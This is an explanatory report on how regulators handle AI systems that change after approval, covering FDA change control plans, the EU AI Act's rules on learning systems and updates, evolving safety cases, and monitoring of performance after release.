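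The plan is less protective than it looks because 40 images are too few. A new version that catches only 80% of misplaced tubes, on average, in patients lying at an angle has about a 29% chance of catching at least 34 of the 40, the 85% needed to pass. With 400 such images and the same pass mark, the chance would be below 1%.

The plan also limits what the maker may change. In the FDA's example, the maker retrains the software on the same images to detect a collapsed lung. The software detects this as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the maker still needs a new application because the plan did not include that use.

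### How many devices have a plan, and do any learn continuously?

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72% of the plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be notified.

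Other counts disagree. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices it covers from 2024, 15 of them in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found only 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for 2024, not 15, so the two studies must have counted differently. Inconsistent records may be part of the reason. For nine of the 34 devices, the reviewers had to settle discrepancies between the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices. By any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan.

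A device with a plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself. Fibresolve's maker retrained it and tested the result before release, and most of the changes planned for the radiology devices were retraining, support for more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for overseeing medical AI, describes the AI devices on the market as "generally locked" after authorisation, so a device that learned from each day's patients without its maker's involvement would be unusual.

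The FDA's guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, and the agency says it will consider plans that include them. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what these updates can do. A certified region of weights might serve as one such boundary, though researchers have demonstrated these regions only on small models and simple tasks.

Testing is another obstacle. If the feeding-tube software adapted separately to each of 300 hospitals, testing every version on 800 local images would take 240,000 images for a single round of updates, and experts would have to determine the correct answer for each one.

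### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more than medicine. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a later change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Article 43 exempts systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

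The exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but providers have less guidance on how to use it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail they must give. On a loose reading of the Act, a provider could write that its hiring software "will learn from recruiters' decisions" and cover almost anything the software might learn. But Article 43 refers to predetermined changes in the system's performance as well as in the system itself, which favours a stricter reading. The provider would then have to describe how well the software will perform after learning, which is hard to know in advance.

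Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased feedback loops as far as possible. For example, if recruiters tend to interview the people whom hiring software ranks highly, and the software learns from those interviews, an early bias in its rankings can enter its training data. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.

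These duties are not yet in full effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on July 27 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products.

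According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. These sections define high-risk systems and include Article 15. Articles 43 and 72 are outside these sections but probably have little practical effect until the definition of a high-risk system applies.

Medical devices in the EU must also meet separate device rules. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in those rules for algorithms that learn after approval, and any significant change to an algorithm requires a new assessment. Makers may respond by freezing their models. The EU is considering a reform that would add change control plans to the device rules, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) cautions that these plans would cover only changes the maker can anticipate when applying for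 approval.

Freezing has its own cost, because a frozen model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A change control plan specifies which updates a maker may release. A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

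For the feeding-tube software, one claim might be that version 3 catches at least 90% of misplaced tubes in adult patients on two named X-ray machines. The test results would be the evidence, and the argument would explain why the test images represent the hospital's patients. If the hospital buys a third type of machine or installs version 4, the old results do not directly support the same claim for the new machine or version.

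*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a traditional safety case stays largely valid until the system's design next changes, but the owner of an AI application may not control when that happens. If the application uses another company's language model, that company may update the model without notice. The paper proposes safety case templates that developers revise with each update and link to current measurements of the system's behaviour.

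*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how a claim could lose its support. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slowing down when radiation exceeds one threshold and stopping when it exceeds a higher one. Each claim in the robot's safety case would be linked to the evidence and assumptions behind it. During use, a monitor would reopen a claim if an assumption failed, such as one about the sensor data, or if confidence in the claim fell below a set level, such as 0.95.

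After a software update, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would then gather new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, prioritizing by safety and cost, and record a new version number for each claim they restored. Evidence would therefore expire when something it depended on changed, rather than on a fixed date.

So far, the researchers have built only the part that works before the robot enters service. It checks mathematical models of the robot and automatically rewrites parts of the argument when some of the results change. They have not yet shown that the monitors would reopen the right claims once the robot is in service, or that engineers could restore those claims quickly enough.

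*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that developers keep numbered versions of the specifications that describe what each learned component assumes and should do. Developers would revise these specifications along with the model, its training data and the conditions in which it operates.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for maintaining an automated vehicle's safety argument from the first design through its years on the road. The paper notes that international regulation already requires a safety argument for type approval, the permission to sell a model of vehicle. The paper's methods for keeping that argument up to date remain proposals.

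Automatic updating also requires someone to link each claim to everything that could undermine it. If a safety case for Waymo's cars had linked the claim about school buses only to the priority-vehicle feature, the claim would have stayed marked as valid after the faulty release, because that release didn't change the feature.

### What happens when a change is unforeseen?

Under the ordinary rules, a US maker assesses any change that its plan doesn't include, and has to apply to the FDA before releasing the change if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A planned change also falls outside the plan if the maker can't follow the agreed method. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one in the plan. The maker then needs a new application, even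 though the plan included the retraining.

A planned change can have an unexpected effect. The FDA gives the example of software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it to detect instability more reliably and finds that it can now also predict instability. The maker can't add this use to the product's label without a new application, because the plan has no test for predictions.

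In this example, the surprise was welcome and the maker noticed it. Retraining can also damage an ability that nobody thought to test. In the feeding-tube illustration, the maker caught the problem with patients lying at an angle only because the plan included images of such patients. Without those images, the same update would have passed and gone to hospitals with the FDA's advance permission.

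A plan's tests can therefore go stale in the same way as a fixed catalogue. A maker can presumably run extra tests of its own when it finds a new kind of failure. But the FDA expects most changes to an authorised plan to require a new application, so formally adding those tests to the plan could be slow.

Under the EU's definition of a substantial modification, an unplanned change requires a new assessment if it affects compliance. Here too, the provider of a learning system first has to notice the change, which is especially hard if the system learns separately from each user.

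Both approaches therefore rely on monitoring after release. The FDA recommends that makers plan how to track harmful events and performance, and asks whether they will be able to restore an earlier version. But in the review of radiology devices, the public summaries of these plans described no continuous performance monitoring and gave no level of decline that would trigger retraining. The makers may have given the FDA more detail, but hospitals and patients can't check it in the summaries.

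According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because makers don't have to report one. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release. The Congressional Research Service reports that some groups are calling for new powers, while others argue that the existing ones are enough.
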